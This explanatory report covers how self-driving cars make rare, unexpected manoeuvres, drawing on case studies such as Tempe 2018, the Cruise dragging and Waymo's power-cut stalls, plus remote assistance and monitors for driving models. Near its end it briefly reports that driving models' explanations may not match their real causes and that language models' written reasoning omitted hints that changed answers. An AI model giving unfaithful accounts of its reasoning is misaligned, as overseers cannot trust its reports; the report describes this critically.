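# Rare unexpected manoeuvres by self-driving cars: how they are detected, reported and classified

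## What counts as a rare, unexpected manoeuvre?

A self-driving car uses computers to steer, brake, accelerate and find a way through traffic in place of a human driver. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system, or ADS. The largest American operator of self-driving cars is Waymo, a taxi service owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It ran in 15 US cities in October 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Nearly all the trips are uneventful, but occasionally a car does something strange, such as driving between cones into a closed freeway lane or moving off past a school bus with its stop arm out. An unexpected manoeuvre is an action by the car that its developer did not intend or that a competent road user would not predict, whether or not it does harm.

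### How the system drives

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the chain of modules that most automated driving systems use. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings, while satellite positioning and motion sensors track the car's position and movement. A perception module, built largely from neural networks, uses this data to identify lane lines, traffic lights and the positions of objects. A prediction module estimates where each moving object will go. A planning module then chooses a route through the city, a behaviour such as changing lane or following the car ahead, and an exact path with speeds and steering angles. A control module converts that path into commands to the steering and brakes. Some systems instead use an end-to-end design, in which a single trained model maps sensor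 data directly to those commands.

An error anywhere along the chain can cause an odd movement. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the planning system won't route the car around her. If the prediction system wrongly predicts that a pedestrian waiting for a bus will step into the road, the car brakes for no reason that bystanders can see.

The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016.

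| Level | Who does the driving | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human; the system only warns or intervenes for a moment | Lane departure warning |
| 1 | The human, while the system either steers or controls speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the human supervises throughout | Lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | The system, within set limits; a human must take over on request | Automated driving in traffic jams |
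| 4 | The system, within set limits, including what to do when something fails | Local driverless taxis |
| 5 | The system, without limits | A car that can drive itself anywhere |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system assists a human driver, who must notice and correct it if it drifts towards a barrier. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task, and only these systems are automated driving systems in the strict sense. Researchers use the term more loosely. Tang and colleagues, for example, sometimes apply it to all levels because many test methods work regardless of level.

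The "set limits" in the table are called the operational design domain (ODD). They are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which a developer designs the system. One taxi service's ODD might include city streets at any hour but exclude freeways and snow. Whether an event happened inside the ODD matters a good deal when judging it, because the developer has promised that the car can cope within those limits.

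### The people around the car

During testing, a safety driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo calls these drivers "autonomous specialists" and withdraws them in stages. In July 2026 it announced that its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver would soon run with nobody at the wheel, first for employees and later for the public. At the time, its newest model, a Hyundai, still had a specialist aboard while driving itself.

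Waymo's researchers call driving without a specialist "rider-only". *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, uses the term to mean that there is no human driver, either in the vehicle or at a distance. Staff elsewhere can still provide remote assistance by answering a car's questions or suggesting a path, but they do not steer, so the ADS is still the driver.

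When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. Some risk remains because a stopped car is still an obstacle. Fortune (2025) reported that during a mass power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections where the traffic lights had gone out, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

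### Rare, unexpected, unsafe

An event can easily be rare, unexpected or a manoeuvre without being all three. People often treat the three words as one idea, partly because the cases that reach the news tend to fit all of them.

In the summer of 2024, Waymo's cars waited and recharged between rides in a parking lot at 2nd and Harrison streets in San Francisco. On 28 July they began honking at each other, sometimes in the small hours. The noise woke one neighbour, Randol White, at around 4 a.m., according to ABC30's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024). Heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* attributes the honking to a safety feature that sounds the horn when another vehicle reverses towards the car. The feature set off chain reactions in a lot full of Waymos.

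Each honk was what the engineers had designed, but they had not intended the cars to honk together, and no neighbour would have predicted it, so the episode was unexpected from both points of view. It disturbed neighbours' sleep but was not unsafe. It was also not rare once it had begun. The honking went on for weeks, and NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reported that it continued after at least two software updates.

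Pulling over for a fire engine is rare per mile driven, but developers plan for it and other drivers expect it. Braking hard for a child who runs into the road is what people want the car to do, but it still risks a collision from behind. Some manoeuvres are both unexpected and unsafe. In May 2024 a Waymo hit a pole, and the following month the company recalled 672 cars to reduce the chance of a repeat. Fortune (2025) described that recall and a federal investigation that spring of Waymo and its rival Zoox over erratic and "unexpected" driving.

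Whether a manoeuvre is "unexpected" also depends on the observer. A long pause before a turn may baffle the driver behind even though the developer programmed it deliberately. A car may also change lanes because of what its engineers would call a bug, but so smoothly that no one else on the road notices. The definition above is broad because it covers both cases. A narrower one would exclude either failures that only the engineers recognise or intended behaviour that the public complains about.

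Whether a manoeuvre counts as rare depends on how often it happens relative to the amount of driving. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, its cars were covering 6 million driverless miles a week by 24 November, up from roughly 3.9 million in the second quarter of the year.

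At that scale, the everyday sense of "rare" is not much use. Waymo equates 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, so its fleet now drives more than six lifetimes' worth every week. If a software quirk appeared once in 10 million miles, hardly any individual motorist would drive far enough to see it, but it would appear somewhere in the fleet about every twelve days. Crashes with a reported injury would still be nearly seven times as common as the quirk. Waymo's published safety data show that its driverless cars were in 0.67 such crashes per million miles up to June 2026, whoever was at fault.

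Miles are also an unsuitable denominator for some incidents, such as the honking, where the cars weren't travelling anywhere. For odd behaviour at pick-up or drop-off, the number of rides is a better base. Using figures from the state's utilities regulator, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. The same figures show that nearly half of the miles are driven without a passenger, so for much of the distance nobody is inside to notice odd behaviour.

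### Odd scenes and odd responses

A manoeuvre is something the car does, and unusual manoeuvres do not always coincide with unusual situations.

A self-driving car can behave oddly in an ordinary scene. In January 2023, Benjamin Shaykin and his son were heading home from a concert in San Francisco when they came upon an empty car stopped in the middle of an intersection, while annoyed drivers honked and steered around it. *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (Guzman, 2023) identifies it as a car from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since shut down. Nothing in the street called for the stop, so onlookers could see no reason for it, though the car's logs may well have recorded one, such as a lost data connection or a phantom obstacle.

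A self-driving car can also respond well to a strange situation. On 6 July 2024, a Waymo car leaving a parking garage on Mission Street in San Francisco stopped for an approaching cyclist. The cyclist passed in front of the car, slowed, reached out and touched it, backed the bicycle up slightly, dropped it and fell to the ground. The car stayed where it was, which was a sound response to a situation few test engineers would have planned for. This account comes from Waymo's own collision report, on file with the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

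During the power cut of December 2025, some Waymos responded poorly to an unusual situation. Most drivers have come across a single dead traffic light, but this outage hit 130,000 homes and businesses. Some of the Waymos that reached dark signals stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking and failed to cross, and the company temporarily suspended its service.

The distinction affects how a developer can fix the problem. If strange scenes cause it, the developer can collect or construct more of them and test the car on each. That does little for a car that halts in an ordinary intersection, because nothing in the scene would have led the developer to choose it for testing.

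### Edge cases, corner cases and the long tail

Three terms for unusual situations run through the technical literature, and authors do not use them in the same way.

Broadly, an edge case is a rare situation that the system must still handle. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, define edge cases more strictly, as statistical outliers that seldom occur in normal operation and lie on the boundaries of the ODD. The cyclist on Mission Street would meet the first condition but arguably not the second, since a city street at one in the afternoon is well inside a robotaxi's ODD. They also distinguish typical scenarios from critical ones, which involve a safety risk, but the classes can overlap, since both edge cases and typical scenarios may be critical.

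In ordinary engineering usage, a corner case is a combination of conditions that cause a problem together, though each alone is unremarkable or merely extreme. Low sun, wet roads and white vans are all common, but a camera that copes with each separately may fail when they occur together. Many writers treat "corner case" and "edge case" as synonyms. Hodge and colleagues say edge cases are hard to describe partly because an obstacle in one place may cause a hazard only if other obstacles stand in particular places. A stricter engineer would call that a corner case.

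The long tail is the whole collection of situations that are each rare but together are not. The name comes from the shape of a graph. If one ranks kinds of situation from the most to the least common, the curve falls steeply and then runs on, low and almost flat, for a very long way. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Let there be 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each of which arises once in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 6 million miles a week will meet any particular kind about once in 17 weeks. It will meet some kind or other 600 times a week, because the rates add up:

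10,000 × (1 / 100,000,000) × 6,000,000 = 600

Usage of "long tail" also varies. Hodge and colleagues nearly equate it with edge cases. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, apply "long-tailed" to road works as a whole class of situation, and even to objects such as cones and barrels. These are common on the road, but Ghosh and colleagues mean that they are scarce in the data. Developers gather most of their recordings with specially equipped cars in a small number of cities, and those recordings contain few road works. So "rare" may mean rare on the road or rare in the training set, and a car can do badly with something that people see every week.

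### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The international standard ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken and the system is running as built. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four numbered areas by whether the developer knows of them and whether the system handles them safely. The examples in the table are illustrative.

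| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Area 1: the car stops at a red light on a clear, dry day, as it has in countless tests. | Area 4: a man in an inflatable dinosaur costume crosses the road. Nobody tested costumes, but the car gives way as it would to any pedestrian. |
| **Unsafe** | Area 2: low sun behind a traffic light washes out the camera image, and the car may miss a red. Engineers have reproduced the problem and are working on it. | Area 3: a lorry carries a set of traffic lights to a building site. The car's software detects a live red signal and brakes hard on the freeway. |

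Any example in the right-hand column is already known to whoever wrote it down. The columns describe what one developer knew at one time, and the rows apply to one system, because a scenario that is safe for one company's car may be unsafe for another's.

The low sun in area 2 is what the standard calls a triggering condition, a feature of the scene that exposes a weakness in the system's design and so leads to a hazard. Developers must identify such conditions and then, as Hodge and colleagues set out, carry out verification and validation. Verification tests the known problems in area 2 to find the boundary at which the system passes from failing to safe. Validation searches area 3 for problems that nobody has yet listed, using methods such as simulation and randomised scenarios. Once a danger is found, it counts as known, and a successful fix makes it safe.

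The grid has no axis for rarity, and it sorts scenarios, whereas schemes for classifying manoeuvres start from what the car did. It is also of little use for harmless oddities. A parking lot full of reversing Waymos was presumably an unknown, safe scenario before 28 July 2024 and became a known, safe one within days, but it was still keeping the neighbours awake.

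## Why do self-driving cars make manoeuvres nobody expected?

Most odd manoeuvres come from a rule or an estimate that had worked well enough in other circumstances. Bystanders see only the movement. Finding the cause requires the data the car recorded, which companies rarely publish. The cases below are at least partial exceptions, because an investigation or a legal duty made public some details of how the cars worked. In the two cases examined most closely, at Tempe and in San Francisco in 2023, investigators found no faulty sensor or computer, and both cars behaved as designed.

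### Misrecognition: Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated testing was travelling at about 45 mph along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. It hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The test operator behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash.

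The car's radar had picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go from its tracking history (where the sensors had already seen it) and any goal associated with its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. An "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier tracking history.

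The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, had Uber play back the sensor data. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
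| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A few successive positions would have shown that she was moving across the road. The software seldom kept her earlier positions for long, and when it did, it predicted that she would travel along the road, because that was the goal it assigned to the class it had put her in. It never classed her as a pedestrian. Doing so might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, though it could project their path from their speed if it kept recognising them.

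At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was in the way of that plan too, and a second rule applied. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and capped how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision needed harder or faster-building braking, the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and used it because its engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, a fault known as phantom braking. After that second, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound a warning and begin to slow gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact.

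A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car just enough room to stop. Within Uber's braking limits, a stop from 45 mph takes about 42 metres, which the car covered in roughly its last two seconds. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late for a full stop. Hard braking would still have made the impact less severe, but the system was designed not to brake for that purpose alone.

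Anyone watching would have thought the car had not detected her. It slowed from 45 to 39 mph, but mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off in automated mode, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies.

That left the operator as the main safeguard. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it faulted Uber for failing to manage limitations the company had anticipated. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and it removed action suppression. Its engineers ran the recorded sensor data through a later version and reported that the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before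 the original time of impact.

### Chains and gates: recall 25E034

The software easily detected the woman in Tempe but had trouble classifying her. A chain across a driveway can be hard even to detect. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of Waymo's system that covered collisions with stationary and semi-stationary objects. The agency cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told it about nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of them.

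Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers the software of 1,212 cars. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded", which leaves open whether the software missed a chain or detected something and judged it harmless. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the form's field for the cause of the defect.

Thin barriers such as chains may be hard for self-driving cars to detect because a lidar unit scans in separate lines. If neighbouring lines are 0.2 degrees apart (an illustrative figure, not Waymo's), they are about 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres, so a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between them. A sagging chain will cross some of the lines, but it may return only a few scattered points, with clear road visible above and below. Perception software has to discard some faint returns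 like these, because spray, exhaust and drifting leaves also produce them. A camera may detect a chain in good light but miss it against dark tarmac.

Human drivers use context to recognise obstacles. Two posts at the entrance to a car park suggest a barrier before the driver can see the chain between them, and the chain means "no entry" as well as "solid object". A self-driving car that rolls into the chain therefore looks absurd, although it may have had very little evidence that anything was there.

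Waymo was working on the problem before NHTSA began asking about it. On 7 November 2024 it released the software that completed the repair, and by 26 December it had updated the whole fleet. Its safety board did not decide on a formal recall until May 2025, so the recall covered software that none of the cars still ran. Waymo wrote that the new version "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, which does not mean that they can no longer happen.

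### A half-right response: recall 26E026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covers 3,791 cars of two hardware generations because, on faster roads, they may slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

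The car had detected the water, so the weakness lay in its response. Waymo left the cause field blank, and the rule behind the response is not public, but a sensible-looking rule might produce it. Most water on a road is shallow, and slowing down is the right way to drive through a puddle. Water 50 centimetres deep looks much the same as water 5 centimetres deep, so the car has to estimate the depth from poor evidence. Stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it. A planner that weighs a possible flood against a probable rear-end collision could select driving through slowly, which offers little protection if the water is deep. Priorities can conflict in a similar way at a stopped school bus or a coned-off lane.

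A car that brakes for a hazard and then drives into it looks worse to bystanders than one that failed to detect it, because the braking suggests that the car had detected the danger. Human drivers do the same when roads flood, but people expect a machine that has detected a hazard to avoid it.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD) as a first remedy. It used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars could run, so that they would be less likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. This did not change how the cars would respond if they met one. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development that May.

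Caution about water can also cause problems. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A car may lose control if it drives into deep water, but if it refuses to continue, it may block a street that other drivers are managing to use.

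### A fallback that did harm: San Francisco, 2023

Developers give self-driving cars fallback manoeuvres for when normal driving has to end. On 2 October 2023, a car performing one of these manoeuvres in San Francisco dragged a badly injured woman along a street.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators, while Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two reports' timelines and draws harsher conclusions about the engineering than Exponent does.

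An empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The Cruise car's software predicted that she would clear its lane in time, and the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she crossed in front of it. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her 2.9 seconds after the first impact.

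The self-driving car's software had predicted a path for the woman and another for the Nissan. It checked each path against the car's own plan but did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. The self-driving car braked a quarter of a second before impact, in response to an unidentified object ahead.

Exponent and Koopman differ over whether the car could have missed her. Exponent calculated that the car would have narrowly avoided her if it had braked when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. But Exponent also judged that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman holds the car to a higher standard because another vehicle had struck a pedestrian a few feet away, in view of the car's sensors, and because the industry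 promotes its cars on their fast reactions.

What came next surprised everyone, and there is little dispute about its causes.

1. The collision detector worked out where the car had been hit by checking where objects had been just beforehand. The woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar units it relied on could see only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. It recorded a side impact.
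2. For a frontal impact with a person, the rules called for an emergency stop. For a side impact they called for an "outermost lane stop", meaning that the car should pull over, out of traffic.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane and had come to a halt. But the map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.
4. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.
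5. Her body held back one of the wheels. The software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault in the car and brought it to a halt. Without that, it might have gone on for as much as 100 feet.

A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

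The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman argues that this made a bad situation worse, and that once the car had probably hit a person, it should have waited for approval from remote staff before moving again.

### What Cruise left out

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging. That day the company met NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and city officials. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed, staff meant to play the full 45-second video without explaining it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. DMV officials said the footage they saw ended at the first stop. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon.

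Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles and describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the first report, due within a day, largely to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. The company repeated that account in the ten-day report and added that there were no updates. It mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward only in the thirty-day report, filed on 3 November after General Motors pressed the point. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive.

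The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and the company later dismissed many of its leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. In June 2024 the utilities regulator approved a settlement that included a $112,500 penalty. In September NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete crash reports. In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

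### One cause, hundreds of cars: the power cut of December 2025

The San Francisco power cut differs from the other cases because each car was individually behaving cautiously. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and may also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

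On 20 December, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, but they sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them, and waited where they were. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Delays in a queue of this kind grow quickly once requests arrive faster than operators can handle them. Suppose all 70 operators are on duty and each handles one request a minute. At 60 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 80, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the newest faces a delay of more than four minutes. These rates are invented, but they show how a system that passes every small test can fail when many more cars need help at once.

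California counts a "stoppage" when a driverless car stands still for two minutes or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them during the outage. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so many must have stalled more than once. Some accounts mistakenly reported the number of stoppages as 1,500 stalled cars. Someone had to retrieve the car in about 60 of the stoppages.

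Even so, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

A bystander at the junction would have seen a car stay stopped with a clear road ahead. The delay came from a queue of requests in a system that also served hundreds of other cars, so nothing in the street explained it. Koopman told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars themselves. His view is persuasive about the staffing, but Waymo's remedy included software that gave the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively.

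Human drivers also get confused by unlit traffic lights, but in different ways, and they don't have to wait for help from the same 70 people. Cars that share software and support staff can all hesitate at once. They can also block one another, as Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed of the pictures from that night. Freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car as a separate case. Crowds can also bring a fleet to a halt. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

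### Can anyone reconstruct the cause when the planner is learned?

Investigators could explain the Tempe and Cruise crashes in such detail because those systems logged the labelled results that one module passed to the next, such as "bicycle", "standing still" and "side impact". Exponent's engineers went through the perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame until they found the wrong entry.

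An end-to-end planner need not log labels such as "side impact". If such a planner had pulled away with someone under the car, the log might hold only the camera images, the path and millions of intermediate numbers with no agreed meaning. Engineers would find no such label and no single rule to correct.

However, the difference is one of degree, because modular systems also contain learned parts. Cruise used a deep learning model to predict how people and vehicles would move. Exponent established that the model predicted the pedestrian would clear the lane in time, but its published analysis does not explain why the model made that prediction.

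Engineers can still experiment on a learned planner by replaying the recorded scene, removing the chain or brightening the pedestrian's coat, and checking whether the path changes. Uber ran a similar test on the Tempe data, but it changed the software and kept the scene the same. Editing the scene can show which features affected the path without anyone having to read the network's internal numbers. Engineers need the exact version of the model that was driving, and the edited scenes must be realistic enough for the results to be informative.

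Some developers also build readable outputs back into their models. In December 2025, Waymo described a driving model that is trained end to end but still outputs explicit objects and road features, with a separate check on the paths it proposes. A log of those outputs would preserve much of the information Exponent relied on, provided that the planner uses those outputs.

In October 2025, Nvidia researchers introduced Alpamayo-R1, a model that writes a short causal explanation along with each planned path. They used additional training to make the explanations and paths agree, which suggests that the two don't always match. Even when they agree, the explanation may not give the real cause, since a model could write "slowing for the cyclist" but slow down because of a shadow. Similarly, Anthropic found in 2025 that language models' written reasoning often omitted a hint that had changed their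 answer. An investigator would do better to treat such an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by replaying the scene without the cyclist.

Learned planners would make only some of these cases harder to explain. The discarded tracking history at Tempe might have been a diffuse weakness that engineers could demonstrate but not locate. The power cut would have been no harder to explain, because the crucial facts were the numbers of requests and staff. The public already lacks an explanation for the cases involving chains and the flooded road, regardless of the planner's design. Waymo has the logs, but the recall filings give no cause for either defect.

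## How do the car and its operator notice that something odd has happened?

Waymo's fleet drives 6 million miles a week, far more than its staff could watch, so software has to pick out the moments for people to review. Some of this software runs in the car and reacts within a fraction of a second, and some searches the recordings hours or weeks later.

### Triggers in the car

The simplest detectors are fixed rules about the car's own movements. A hard-braking trigger saves the recording if the car slows faster than a set threshold. A car that stops from 30 mph in three seconds, for example, slows at about 4.5 metres per second squared. Similar rules cover swerves and sudden changes in braking force. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) cites earlier research that linked jerky driving to a higher crash risk, and other work that found sudden evasive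 action identified conflicts with pedestrians better than measures such as time to collision. California has also set a braking threshold for its official reports.

Other triggers detect contact. Waymo described its response to a suspected collision when it answered questions about remote staff that Senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies in February 2026. An alert should reach a remote operator in about 100 milliseconds so that a person can confirm the collision, but the car will pull over even without confirmation. Such detectors can get details wrong, as when the Cruise car's detector misidentified where the impact had been.

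Fault checks monitor the driving software itself and respond when a module delivers results late, the planner finds no acceptable path, or two measurements conflict. A fault check finally stopped the Cruise car.

Developers can write many of these rules. In 2021 Tesla's head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, said the company had 221 triggers for collecting recordings from customers' cars, according to the Chinese car site 42HOW. Some responded to things other than the driver's behaviour, such as mismatches between radar and camera data. But rules about jolts and faults will miss a car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus, because nothing in its motion or software looks wrong.

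### Requests for remote assistance

A car can also signal trouble by requesting help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its remote specialists respond to requests from a lorry, for example at an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests, some from passengers, and cannot connect to a car at will. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) also rules out continuous monitoring by remote staff. Remote staff therefore generally look at a car only after something has prompted them to.

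Remote assistance is a poor way to detect mistakes that the software makes with high confidence. If the software wrongly classifies a closed lane as open, for example, the mistake does not trigger a request for help. The software estimates its confidence from the same sensor data and models that produced the mistake. A classifier with labels only for vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles may also give one of those labels a high score when the object is something else.

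A request does not always mean that the car is stuck. Waymo's software may request more context even when it could carry on, and it settles the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. The mix of requests also changes as the software improves. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, a drop the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total rose or fell.

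Senator Edward J. Markey's office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026. The report is the work of his staff rather than a Senate committee, though the trade press called it a Senate report. Its main finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests would be a poor measure of how well its system drives.

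Waymo's point about the raw number is reasonable, since its software withdraws so many requests. A more useful figure would be the share of known odd manoeuvres during which the car requested help, which would measure how often the car detects its own problems. None of the seven replies includes this figure.

The report also found that Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents were in the Philippines and held Philippine rather than American driving licences. Average one-way transmission delays across the industry ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Markey's office warns that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has set a limit for remote assistance. The delay matters less when staff only give advice, because an agent takes seconds to read a request and respond.

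Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

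### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes

Engineers can add a separate monitor that does not rely on the driving software's own estimates of its uncertainty. One common type checks whether the current scene resembles the training data. As a neural network processes camera images, it turns them into long lists of numbers, called its internal representation. Engineers collect these lists from the training data and fit a statistical model to them. The monitor calculates how probable a new scene's list is under that model. An improbable list gets a high out-of-distribution score, meaning the scene is unlike those in training.

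Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such scores predict errors. They ran LaneSegNet, a model that maps nearby lanes from camera images, on the public OpenLane-V2 dataset. They counted a frame as a failure if the mapped lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. They rated each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

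The out-of-distribution scores reached only 0.64 to 0.73. The best of them flagged 16% of the frames, but removing those frames lowered the average error by only about 6%, since many failures happened in familiar scenes and many strange scenes caused no trouble. A monitor trained on past failures reached 0.78 using the same kind of internal data.

A monitor that used only the lane map LaneSegNet produced scored 0.825. The same pattern appeared with VAD, an end-to-end planner, on the nuScenes dataset. Here a failure meant that the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the recorded one. A monitor using VAD's internal data scored 0.868, while one using the car's motion, its route command and the planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal data to the outputs brought no clear improvement for either model. An outside assessor without access to a model's internals might therefore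 monitor it just as well, at least for systems like these two.

Reconstruction error is another measure of unfamiliarity. A network called an autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. If engineers train it on ordinary driving, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly, so the system flags images that differ greatly from their rebuilt copies. The error reflects how unusual a scene looks rather than how dangerous it is, so confetti on the road could produce a large error, while a school bus with its stop arm out may produce a small one.

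A third approach is to measure disagreement between models. Engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and run them on the same scene. The copies' outputs tend to agree where the training data was enough to determine the answer and differ where it was not. But copies trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, which this method would miss because their outputs agree.

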